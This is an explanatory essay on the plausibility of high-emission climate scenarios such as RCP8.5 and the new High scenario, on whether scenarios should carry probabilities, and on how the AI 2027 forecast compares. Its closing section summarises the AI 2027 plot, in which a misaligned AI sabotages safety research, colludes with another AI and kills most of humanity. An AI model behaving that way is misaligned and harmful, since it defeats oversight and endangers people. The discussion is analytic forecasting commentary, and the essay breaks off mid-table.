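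A few years of new data cannot explain the gap between 35% and less than 1%. Both estimates depend heavily on long-run assumptions. For example, rapid economic growth produces emissions like those of RCP8.5 only if fossil fuels power it, so an estimate that allows for very fast growth but not equally for cheap clean energy will be high. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, given what has happened to energy costs, but it is not a measurement either.

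The IPCC moved closer to the critics' view in its Sixth Assessment. The 2021 volume on climate science assigned no likelihood to the scenarios, though it acknowledged the debate about the highest ones. The 2022 volume on cutting emissions concluded that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely since the previous assessment, but did not rule them out.

Estimates of warming under current policies are now well below 4 °C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8 °C this century, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully carry out their pledges. The previous year's estimate for current policies was 3.1 °C, but 0.1 °C of the drop comes from a change of method, and UNEP expects the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' policies, has lowered its estimate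 from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* by Hausfather, Peters and Forster.

These are central estimates. Governments could strengthen or repeal the policies behind them, and the climate may respond more or less strongly than expected. For one version of the current-policy path, Hausfather and colleagues give a range of 2.1 to 3.7 °C, with about a 2% chance of 4 °C or more by 2100. Mann had relied on a considerably higher estimate of that risk in his reply to the *Nature* comment.

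### The judgement of April 2026

When Van Vuuren and colleagues set the upper end of the range of scenarios for the next IPCC report, they concluded that emissions like those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and the recent course of emissions. They cited the 2020 comment by Hausfather and Peters in support.

The reasons are connected, because government support has helped make renewables cheap, and cheap renewables have helped hold emissions down. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not make the geological objection that there was never enough coal to produce such high emissions, though they cite Ritchie and Dowlatabadi among those who questioned the extreme scenarios.

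By their definition of "plausible", the verdict means that they consider the likelihood of SSP5-8.5's emissions negligible. They set no numerical threshold for this subjective judgement and note that views of plausibility change over time, as they have across successive IPCC reports. They gave others the chance to object in several rounds of review. They sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people in late 2023 and opened the proposal to scientists and other users in May 2024, before the journal's own public review.

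All the new scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to farming, energy use and economic growth. One reason is that other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate this damage, and would count it twice if it were already included. Leaving it out means that a high-emissions future is plausible only on the assumption that severe warming does not disrupt the economy producing the emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the omission matters most for the highest scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

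The low end of the range also moved up. Many of the older low-emission pathways had emissions falling fast from 2020, which did not happen, and Van Vuuren and colleagues now regard at least a temporary rise above 1.5 °C as unavoidable. They removed futures at both ends that no longer fitted the data, which counts somewhat against the idea that they revised the range to make the future look better or worse.

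### The new High scenario

The new highest-emissions scenario is called High, and its designers asked for emissions "as high as plausible". In High, countries abandon climate policies and stop cooperating on environmental problems. Interest in fossil fuels revives, people adopt more energy-intensive ways of living, and low-emission technology no longer develops as it has. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that local opposition might block wind farms, for instance, or that material shortages and trade barriers might end the long fall in the cost of batteries and solar panels.

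The designers say that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and they expect people to judge it less likely than the scenarios in the middle of the range. The modelling teams tried both a fast-growing world and one of hostile, inward-looking countries. The designers chose the hostile world because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying risk. The fast-growing world often produced slightly more emissions, so High is not quite literally "as high as plausible".

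The April paper showed only provisional emissions. It put the top of the range in 2100 at about a third above today's emissions, with warming of almost 3.5 °C. The teams have since finished their runs, and Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, reported in July that the final High had come out lower than the April placeholder. The ScenarioMIP team released the underlying data on 1 September. Hausfather ran them through a simple climate model, alongside the older pathways:

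| | SSP5-8.5 | High (final) | Medium (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 (billion tonnes) | about 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming in 2100, central estimate | 4.6 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |
| Warming in 2100, 5–95% range | 3.5–6.2 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |

The Medium scenario continues the policies in force in 2025. In the High scenario, yearly emissions at the end of the century are less than half those of SSP5-8.5. Cumulative emissions, which matter more for warming, are about half. The revision since April barely changed the calculated temperature, as Hausfather and colleagues had also calculated about 3.3 °C from the provisional version. Climate modellers have not yet published results from their full models, and those results may differ.

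High also has lower emissions than SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the older pathways in common use. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 as implausible, but Pielke counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios their paper ruled out. His reading is a fairly natural one, because if High is about as high as emissions could plausibly go, SSP3-7.0, with a third more carbon dioxide, is hard to call plausible.

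Lower emissions do not remove the risk of extreme warming. IAMC, the modelling consortium that produced the scenarios, notes in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is. In the High scenario, warming also continues after 2100, and Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at about 60%.

### Pielke's doubts about High

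Pielke had expected to have the old argument again. He complains that the committee released no formal analysis of whether High is plausible, and does his own in Pielke (2026), *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*. He considers High's coal use extreme and unlikely, but plausible. It reaches 247 exajoules in 2100, one and a half times its 2025 level, while coal's share of the world's energy stays roughly the same, at 27%.

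Pielke doubts High's assumptions about carbon intensity, the amount of carbon emitted per unit of energy. He borrows the test from Jesse Ausubel of Rockefeller University, who in 1995 criticised the IPCC's first business-as-usual scenario for assuming that carbon intensity would stop falling after more than a century of decline. By Pielke's figures, it fell from 0.795 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 1900 to 0.516 in 2024. He calculates the trend at 0.40% a year, which would bring it to 0.370 in 2100. In High, it falls at the historical rate until 2050 and then stops falling, so it is 0.471 in 2100. Pielke finds this implausible on its face, though he says he would like to hear the justification.

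High looks more plausible against the long-run trend in carbon intensity than against the recent one. Pielke's own figures put carbon intensity at 0.554 in 1990, which means it has fallen by only about 0.2% a year since then. Continuing at that pace would give roughly 0.44 in 2100, much closer to High. High is supposed to sit at the edge of what could happen, so a gap of this size does not seem to rule it out.

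The timing is odder, because the slowdown doesn't begin until 2050. Van Vuuren and colleagues had explained in April that the High scenario explores a deep departure from current trends, including stalled technology, which explains the slowdown in general terms but not its start date. If governments roll back their policies in the next few years, one might expect progress to slow soon afterwards. Pielke calls his analysis work in progress, and the modelling teams may have a good explanation in the details of their runs.

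An older objection concerns how people will use the scenario. *Climate science is about to make a huge mistake*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned before the set was final that climate modellers were again giving the most extreme scenario the highest priority. The objection applies even if High is plausible, because researchers tend to use the scenario with the most model runs.

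### Whether climate policy averted RCP8.5

Van Vuuren and colleagues write that high emissions "have become implausible", which implies that they were once plausible. Pielke denies that they ever were. He gives the analogy of a father whose son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. The father extends the trend, expects his son to be nine feet tall at 28, and takes him to a doctor, who recommends a balanced diet and plenty of sleep. When the boy stops growing at six feet two, the father concludes that the advice worked. In Pielke's view, climate scientists who credit policy with averting RCP8.5 make the same mistake.

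The two sides also use the word "plausible" differently. Pielke calls a scenario plausible if its assumptions fitted the theory and evidence available when it was built, and later events cannot change that. Van Vuuren and colleagues treat plausibility as a judgement about likelihood, which people should update over time. RCP8.5 could have failed Pielke's standard in 2011 and also have become less likely since.

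Pielke takes his opponents to imply that the world was once heading for about 4.8 °C of warming and that policy has lowered this to about 2.7 °C. Some statements he quotes do suggest this. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate science, said the scenarios' retirement showed that climate policies "do consistently reduce global warming". But Hausfather and colleagues place RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time and say it was never a likely outcome. They also concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible", though they think a doubling was possible.

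They divide the difference between RCP8.5 and the provisional Medium scenario into two parts:

RCP8.5 − current policies = (RCP8.5 − average baseline) + (average baseline − current policies)

1.7 °C = 1.0 °C + 0.7 °C

The average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database gives about 3.5 °C of warming in 2100, and the Medium scenario gives about 2.8 °C. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this 0.7 °C difference to policy and technology. The remaining 1.0 °C of the drop in projected warming reflects an unusually high starting scenario rather than warming that was averted.

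The 0.7 °C depends entirely on the average baseline being about right, and that average could be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the database dates from 2022, so some of its baselines already include cheaper clean energy. This would make the average too low and understate the achievement. Pielke, by contrast, says that all the RCP and SSP scenarios share the return-to-coal theory. If the baselines in the database share it too, their average is too high, since averaging can't remove an error they have in common.

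The 90th percentile is RCP8.5's rank among the scenarios that modellers chose to publish. Modellers do not draw scenarios at random from possible futures, so the rank does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded.

Whether RCP8.5 was plausible when it was created depends on what people knew by 2011, and here Pielke has the stronger argument. Ausubel had objected to a very similar assumption in 1995, estimates of coal reserves were available, and solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades. But global emissions had risen by 30% in ten years and clean energy was still expensive, so continued growth in fossil fuel use did not look absurd. That makes the high emissions in RCP8.5 understandable, but it does much less to justify the particular amount of coal the scenario assumed.

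Coal's share of the world's energy began to fall around 2013, Pielke notes, two years before governments agreed the Paris climate accord. The accord therefore can't have started the decline. UNEP still credits it with a key role in lowering warming projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But Hausfather and colleagues say its effect is hard to isolate, and that expected emissions would probably have fallen without it as clean energy became cheaper.

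Researchers disagree about why clean energy became cheaper. Pielke regards the fall in solar costs since 2011 as the continuation of a fifty-year trend, which RCP8.5's authors should have expected. Hausfather and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments produced much of the trend. American public research helped commercialise solar power in the 1970s, subsidies in Japan and Germany paid for larger deployment in the 1990s and 2000s, and China then invested heavily in manufacturing.

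Both can be right, as the usual formula for falling technology costs shows:

cost after n doublings of capacity = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

Here r is the share by which the cost falls each time the total installed capacity doubles. With r at 10%, ten doublings bring the cost down to 35% of where it started. With r at 20%, five doublings bring it to 33%. Pielke's complaint is mostly that the modellers set r too low, which was a mistake about technology that no policy was needed to correct. Subsidies work mainly through n, by paying for panels that nobody would otherwise have bought yet. A steady fall in cost over fifty years does not reveal how many of the doublings would have happened anyway. (Some of the support was also industrial or energy policy, which its sponsors might have pursued without any concern about the climate.)

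The most direct test would be to rerun the 2011 models with tighter limits on coal and a realistic value of r, but still without climate policy or subsidies for clean energy. If they gave warming of about 3 °C, close to the warming expected under current policies, most of the apparent progress would come from correcting a bad baseline. A result of 3.5 °C or more would support Hausfather and colleagues. The test would not be conclusive, because someone would have to choose how fast solar power spreads without subsidies. Such choices matter a lot, since some published no-policy scenarios from the time of the RCPs had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5. The world's present course is roughly comparable to that pathway, so it does not prove that policy reduced emissions.

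Guided Civic Revival's *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* takes a middle position. Its author thinks climate scientists were right to update but took too long, and calls it "revisionist history" to say that climate policy is the main reason RCP8.5 is implausible. That seems about right for RCP8.5 itself, whose coal assumptions were very doubtful from the start, but it doesn't mean that policy has achieved little. Pielke's argument shows that 1.7 °C is far too much to credit to policy and technology. To show that 0.7 °C is also too much, he would need a better estimate of where the world was heading without them.

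## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The designers of the RCPs attached no likelihoods to them, following the IPCC's example from 2000. The IPCC's set that year contained 40 scenarios from six computer models, and its writing team presented six as the main examples. The team called these six "equally sound" and said this did not mean equally likely, but gave no other guidance on what it meant.

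Critics wanted to know how likely the scenarios were. In one of the six, A2, people emit about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, and in another, B1, about 19 billion. Users could not tell how likely the world was to end up above the first figure or below the second, or whether all 40 scenarios together covered 90% of the possibilities or 99%. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, written for the US Climate Change Science Program, the IPCC's writers ruled out probabilities at the start, partly because they were borrowing Shell's method of building scenarios from stories. By the time the dispute became prominent they had disbanded and could hardly have added probabilities, but they also defended the decision on principle.

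### Schneider's objection

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2001 that people who have to respond to climate change need to know how likely its effects are. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues summarise the debate in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008). Schneider's argument assumes that good decisions about risk require probabilities, that users will make up their own if experts don't supply any, and that the experts' guesses will be better than theirs.

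Researchers who needed probabilities for the IPCC's scenarios soon assigned their own. In a 2001 paper, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely to estimate the chances of different amounts of warming. Other researchers counted scenarios or spread the probability evenly over the whole range. The IPCC's writers had explicitly denied that their main scenarios were equally likely, but researchers had no other weights to use.

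The third premise depends on what a probability is. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often each outcome occurs. *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, describes such probabilities as degrees of belief, which scientists base on a mixture of evidence and judgement. For example, scientists might confidently assign a low probability to a runaway greenhouse effect without ever having observed one. The IPCC (2007) reports the argument that experts should assign the probabilities because they have established techniques for controlling well-known biases, which most users lack.

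Experts are also overconfident, and the techniques reduce this without removing it. The Climate Change Science Program's team adds that there is no generally accepted way to combine the estimates of experts who disagree. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) write in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that politicians tend to find most credible the experts whose probabilities suit their existing values. If so, even when probabilities are published, users might still choose the ones they prefer from several respectable estimates.

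Lempert and colleagues mainly argue against the first premise. They call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the inputs to a model are, or how to value the outcomes. In such cases, they recommend starting with the available policies instead of a forecast. Analysts test each policy against thousands of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and look for cheap ways to protect against those. They aim for a robust policy, one that does fairly well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

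This approach does reduce the need for probabilities, but it does not remove it. Suppose that a port can raise its sea wall for 10 million dollars, and that the higher wall would prevent 100 million dollars of damage in a severe scenario and none otherwise. On average, the wall pays for itself if

P(severe) × 100 million > 10 million, or P(severe) > 10%

The port's managers need to know whether the probability is above 10%, but not whether it is 20% or 40%. (They could also look for a hedge, such as cheap foundations that would let them add height later.) Lempert and colleagues accept this use of probabilities, and their own method ends with a few probabilities for the risks that remain even under a robust policy. Even this easier question can be hard to answer. For RCP8.5, Christensen and colleagues' 35% chance of exceeding the pathway's emissions is above the port's threshold, while more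 recent estimates of less than 1% are below it.

### The reply from the scenario writers

Two of the scenario writers, Grubler and Nakicenovic, answered Schneider in *Nature* in July 2001. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

The case against assigning probabilities to scenarios starts from a difference between physical systems and people, which van Vuuren and Riahi set out in their slides *Probabilistic scenario analysis*. The climate follows physical laws, so modellers can expect past relationships to hold in future and can estimate probabilities from the parameter values that reproduce the historical record. But emissions depend on people's decisions, and people can react to the forecast. If scientists announced a 60% chance of very high emissions, governments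 might respond by cutting them, and the forecast would no longer hold. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such behaviour "largely intractable" for prediction.

Schneider answered that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for things they cannot measure, in physics as well as in social science. The two also seem to differ only in degree. Demographers routinely publish probabilistic projections of population, which depends on the choices of billions of people. But the Climate Change Science Program's team acknowledges that forecasters have done much worse with technological innovation. This matters for RCP8.5 because so much depended on the price of solar panels.

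The same team thinks the worry about self-defeating forecasts is exaggerated. A forecast of global emissions could defeat itself only if it greatly changed its users' behaviour and those users had a great deal of control over global emissions. A scenario without a probability can also frighten a government into acting, so leaving out probabilities does not avoid the problem.

A better version of the objection is that a single probability for RCP8.5 cannot serve every user. A water manager in Spain cannot affect global emissions and should want a forecast that includes whatever climate policies governments are likely to adopt. A government deciding whether to adopt those policies should not use the same forecast. If it rejected strict policy because the forecast showed that high emissions were unlikely, it would be relying on the policy it had just rejected. It needs probabilities conditional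 on each option, including doing nothing.

Grubler and Nakicenovic also thought that experts who assign probabilities in ignorance hide that ignorance. An expert who says "20%" may have excellent evidence or almost none, and readers can't tell which from the number. The usual reply is that an expert who knows less should give a wider distribution. This helps, but the distribution can become too wide to be useful.

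Climate modellers cannot literally follow the advice to study all the potential outcomes, because they only have enough computer time for a handful of scenarios. Whoever chooses those scenarios is already making rough judgements about likelihood.

Each side seems to be right about a different part of a scenario. The Climate Change Science Program's team concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, such as global emissions, and weakest when it is a complex story about society. The IPCC's writers thought of their scenarios as stories, but most users ignored the stories and took only the emissions figures, so they had good reason to ask for probabilities. The case is also stronger when a set of scenarios has many different users, since they cannot all ask its designers what they meant.

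### Why a rank is not a probability

RCP8.5 is near the 90th percentile of published scenarios, but that does not mean there is a 10% chance of exceeding it. Marcus Sarofim and colleagues point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that modellers did not design those scenarios to be equally likely.

A scenario's rank among published scenarios can change substantially even when the world's prospects have not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that modellers have published 100 scenarios, and ten of them have a forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre. A research project then asks several teams to run the same coal-heavy story through their models, which adds 20 more scenarios above that level. The share above it rises from 10% to 25% (30 out of 120).

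According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many researchers start a new study from a well-known scenario, or test a new model by making it reproduce an old one. Others write scenarios to examine a particular policy or danger. The published scenarios are therefore partly copies of one another, and they reflect what modellers found interesting as much as what they expected.

RCP8.5 is also ranked only against scenarios with no climate policy. Even a perfect random sample of such futures would give only the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 *if governments adopted no climate policy*. Suppose that chance was 10%, the chance of no climate policy was 30%, and emissions could not exceed RCP8.5 with climate policy. The overall chance of exceeding RCP8.5 would then be 10% × 30%, or 3%.

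RCP8.5's rank among modellers' baselines shows only that it was an unusual baseline. Critics who argue that the world was unlikely to follow it need evidence about coal, technology and economic growth.

### Attempts to calculate the probabilities

Several groups have tried to go beyond ranking scenarios. As a compromise, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues kept four of the IPCC's stories in 2008 and assigned probabilities only *within* each one. The growth of the world economy, for instance, is easier to predict if one assumes rapid globalisation. They sampled inputs to an energy model in this way for 750 runs, and found that emissions over the century could range from about 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide without climate policy. The total for SSP5-8.5 is well inside that range. But the method doesn't estimate which story is more likely, so it can't produce an overall probability.

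In *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler model, which they could run millions of times. It has one world population, one world economy and four kinds of energy technology, two of them fossil. They fitted it to data from 1820 to 2019 and to expert assessments of future population, growth and emissions. They included only climate policies that had already affected the data. Their median projection for total emissions from 2020 to 2100 was 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a 90% range of 1,500 to 3,000. SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 were both well outside that range.

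They then varied their assumptions. A low estimate of fossil fuel resources reduced the top of the range to 2,600 billion tonnes, and a high estimate raised it to 3,400 billion, mostly because of coal. A much more pessimistic assumption about clean energy made almost no difference. They had required the model to match the shares of coal and clean energy in 2019, which largely fixed the date when clean energy reaches half the total, at around 2071. Fitting the model only to the years since 1950 had a larger effect, producing faster economic growth and higher emissions by 2100.

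Srikrishnan and colleagues tested the model by giving it data up to 1899 and projecting the next 120 years. The projection did not reproduce the rapid rise in emissions after 2000. In a second test, they withheld random 40-year blocks of emissions data, and the model's 90% ranges contained about 93% of the withheld data, close to the expected 90%. Neither test addresses the model's main limitation for judging RCP8.5, which is that it does not let the world return to an older technology after moving away from it. RCP8.5 depends on a return to coal, so the model could hardly have given it much probability, and the low probability it did give is weaker evidence against RCP8.5 than it looks.

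Sarofim and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. They started with 10,000 equally probable emissions paths from Resources for the Future, which are based mainly on experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. The experts had been told to allow for future climate policy. The team ran each path through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with the historical record, which gave about ten million outcomes. The median forcing in 2100 was 5.1 watts per square metre. The chances of exceeding various levels were as follows:

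| Forcing (watts per square metre) | 2100 | 2150 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8.5 | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| Above 7.0 | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| Above 6.0 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| Above 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |

In this ensemble, carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 have only a 0.03% chance of exceeding those of SSP5-8.5. A forcing above 8.5 in that year is also unlikely, but about 18 times as likely as that. Forcing depends on the carbon cycle and methane as well, and the uncertainty they add makes extreme values more likely. In a normal distribution, for example, the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.13%. If an independent source of uncertainty makes the standard deviation 20% larger, the same threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance rises to 0.6%. Anyone who quotes a probability for "RCP8.5" should therefore say whether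 it refers to the emissions or to the forcing.

The tails are also the least reliable part of the calculation. Sarofim and colleagues say their probabilities deserve some scepticism there, and their climate model leaves out the carbon that thawing permafrost would release.

The two recent studies give very different probabilities for much less extreme futures. In the Resources for the Future projections, carbon dioxide emissions from 2020 to 2100 have a 26% chance of exceeding those of SSP4-6.0, or about 3,300 billion tonnes. In Srikrishnan and colleagues' standard case, they have only about a 5% chance of exceeding 3,000 billion. That total leaves out land-use emissions, and adding 4 billion tonnes a year for these would bring it to roughly 3,300 billion as well. One would expect the first probability to be the lower one, since only the experts behind it allowed for new climate policies.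 Srikrishnan and colleagues suggest that their model's emissions may be too low because it treats the world as one economy, which switches to clean energy at a pace that depends heavily on rich countries.

Estimates have also changed over time. About 15 years before the 2024 study, another team's probabilistic projections implied a more than 10% chance that forcing would exceed 8.5 by 2100. Sarofim and colleagues attribute most of the decline to lower expected emissions, as technology improved and governments adopted policies. Probabilities should change with new evidence, but a planner who had relied on the earlier figure would have prepared for a very different range of futures. It therefore seems wise to treat 0.5% as "quite unlikely, on present evidence" rather than as a measurement.

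### Why ScenarioMIP still declines

When Van Vuuren and colleagues designed the ScenarioMIP set for 2026, they knew of several probabilistic studies, including the Resources for the Future projections. They called such work valuable but did not take the same approach, because researchers disagree on the methods and judgements it requires. They left it to others to study the scenarios' likelihood once the emissions data were ready.

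The gap between 26% and 5% gives this reason some support. A committee that had to agree on one number would probably have argued for a long time, and users might have trusted the result too much. But the designers still made judgements of likelihood. They ruled out the emissions of SSP5-8.5 and expect people to consider both the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those in between.

It is reasonable to make rough judgements and refuse precise ones, since more people can agree on the rough ones. The drawback, which Schneider identified, is that people who need a precise figure will still have to find one. An insurer who needs a probability for the High scenario may well divide 100% by seven, the number of scenarios in the set.

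### Weights in AI scenarios

AI forecasters have been more willing to publish probabilities. The AI Futures Project gives each author's probability distribution for when AI will reach certain levels of capability. Keeping the distributions separate shows readers where the authors disagree and avoids the problem of combining their views. Probabilities are also best suited to single quantities, such as dates.

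However, a probability distribution over dates does not give the probability of the story in *AI 2027*. Someone could accept the distributions completely and still think both endings are improbable. The dates concern when a capability arrives, while the endings depend on how companies and governments respond. Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection applies mostly to the endings.

The objection about self-defeating forecasts may also be stronger for AI than for emissions. A few companies and governments strongly influence how fast the most advanced systems develop, and they are likely to read such forecasts. If they slowed development in response to a forecast, it could turn out to be wrong.

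The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts wrote for governments, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead describe possible courses for AI up to 2030. This is closer to the IPCC's practice. It helps a government check whether its plans would work in both a slowdown and an acceleration, but it is less helpful to a ministry that can afford to prepare properly for only one of them.

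### What a reader can infer from an unweighted set

Designers normally include a scenario in a set because they think it likely enough to be worth studying. Readers can't infer that the scenarios are equally likely, that the middle one is the most likely, or that the future must fall between the extremes. They have a ranking only where the designers give one, as with High and Very Low.

Some conclusions don't depend on how likely each scenario is. If a reservoir runs dry in every scenario, its managers should prepare for that. Probabilities also matter less when the scenarios lead to similar results. Hausfather's central estimates of warming in 2100 for ScenarioMIP's final High and Medium scenarios differ by only 0.4 °C, which is small compared with the uncertainty within each scenario. Someone planning for the temperature in 2100 could be quite wrong about the relative chances of High and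 Medium with little effect on the plan. Misjudging the chances would matter much more if the set included SSP5-8.5.

If a plan is worth its cost under High but wasteful under Medium, people cannot decide whether to adopt it from the scenarios alone. Anyone who adopts it is assigning some probability to High, and others can check the decision only if they know roughly how much.

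## What AI 2027 claimed about 2027

AI 2027 depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and its authors meant the scenario as a forecast. But in April 2025 all five thought superhuman AI would probably take longer. The website included this view from the start, but readers could much more easily find that the scenario was meant as a forecast.

### The story and its two endings

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves. They are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its government starts pooling the work of Chinese AI companies under one of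 them, DeepCent.

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. This multiple rises to ten in June and about fifty in September, when Agent-4 appears. If the company keeps racing, by December it has artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

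Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Co-author Eli Lifland summarised what happens next in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

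In the race ending, OpenBrain continues developing AI without slowing down. Its AI builds successors that share its goals, and from 2028 robots build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal that appears to end the arms race, but both are misaligned, and in 2030 they use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer way of developing AI. Its new systems have the intended goals, and America reaches a similar deal with China, whose AI is still misaligned. Lifland said that even in this ending humanity gets luckier than it should, because the company has too little time to be confident that its changes worked.

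### What the authors committed themselves to

AI 2027 opens by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. This prediction would still be right if superhuman AI arrived in 2031, four years later than in the story, and had transformed the economy by 2035. It has no probability attached, so we can't tell whether Kokotajlo and colleagues were 60% or 95% confident in it.

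In the next sentence, AI 2027 calls the scenario a "best guess about what that might look like", which is a weaker claim. A person can be very sure that something will happen and still only guess at the details. AI 2027 then says that it aims to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, and concedes that this means depicting one of many possible futures.

The strongest statement about the story is that its goal is predictive accuracy, which comes after a denial that AI 2027 is a recommendation. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they are emphatically not doing this and hope that what they depict does not happen. The stated goal is not a claim of success, since a forecaster can aim for accuracy and still think that a particular forecast will probably be wrong.

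The notes also contain forecasts of individual numbers. AI 2027 forecast that agents would score 65% in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70%. It also forecast that annual spending on data centres would double to 400 billion dollars during 2025. Readers can check these figures without deciding what the whole story was supposed to mean.

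The authors hardly commit to other details. OpenBrain signs a particular type of contract with the US Department of Defense, but the authors say in a note that they are "not at all confident" that this is the most likely arrangement. They chose it to be specific. They also commit little to the goals that the AI ends up with, which are much more important. Lifland recalled in the interview that the team gave the goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They had written out several hypotheses and used the one that seemed most likely.

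Kokotajlo and colleagues were more confident about the early part of the story. In a box at the end of the scenario's 2026 section, they explain that they based the first two years largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards AI speeds up AI research, which they consider much harder to predict. During that year AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They call this pace roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The same progress would then take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, ending as late as the end of 2031. The late-2027 dates therefore have a wide margin of error even if everything up to January 2027 happens on time.

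The dates for the steps after the superhuman coder are also partly conditional, because the team modelled those steps on the assumption that it arrived in March 2027. A reader who expects it in 2030 could accept the rest of the timetable and shift it three years later.

### Why this is a forecast and RCP8.5 is not

Researchers chose the forcing of RCP8.5 to cover the top of the published range, and picked a scenario that reached it. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead wrote AI 2027 forward from the present, repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", as they put it in the preface to the PDF edition. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation around a table, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not trying to reach any particular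 outcome when they wrote the race ending.

Emissions far below RCP8.5 would not prove its designers wrong, since they attached no likelihood to it. AI 2027, by contrast, was meant to be judged by events. It set out to make concrete predictions and invited others to publish their disagreements, so that people could "evaluate years later who was right". That invitation makes sense only for a forecast. Presenting the forecast as a story does not change this, just as a weather forecaster who describes tomorrow hour by hour is still predicting the weather.

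Some evidence supports the gentler reading, in which AI 2027 is mainly an aid to thinking. AI 2027 calls its own task impossible and compares it to the US military's exercises about a war over Taiwan, which are useful even if no war happens. In the post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues described themselves as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. The PDF preface sets a lower standard than the website. It says that the writers revised the scenario until they thought it plausible and that much of it is guesswork, and it does not mention predictive accuracy. In August 2026 Lifland described the aim as making the story as plausible as possible given its level of detail.

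These passages show that AI 2027 had several purposes, but they don't cancel its stated one. AI 2027 was presented as a best guess, which military exercises usually are not. The gentler reading shows at most that the authors would have thought the story worth writing even if they expected it to be wrong in many places.

The slowdown ending is close to a scenario in the climate scientists' sense. The authors wrote it because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and they say it was harder to write because they had to steer a difficult situation towards a good result. Lifland described it as an answer to what success would look like *if* it happened. The authors also worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. The remark about predictive accuracy therefore applies much better to the race ending.

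### The most likely year and the middle year

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread probability over many years. The mode is the year with the most probability. The median is the point with half the probability before it and half after. They can be several years apart, as in this invented distribution for the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year | Probability of arriving that year | Probability of having arrived by the end of it |
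|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
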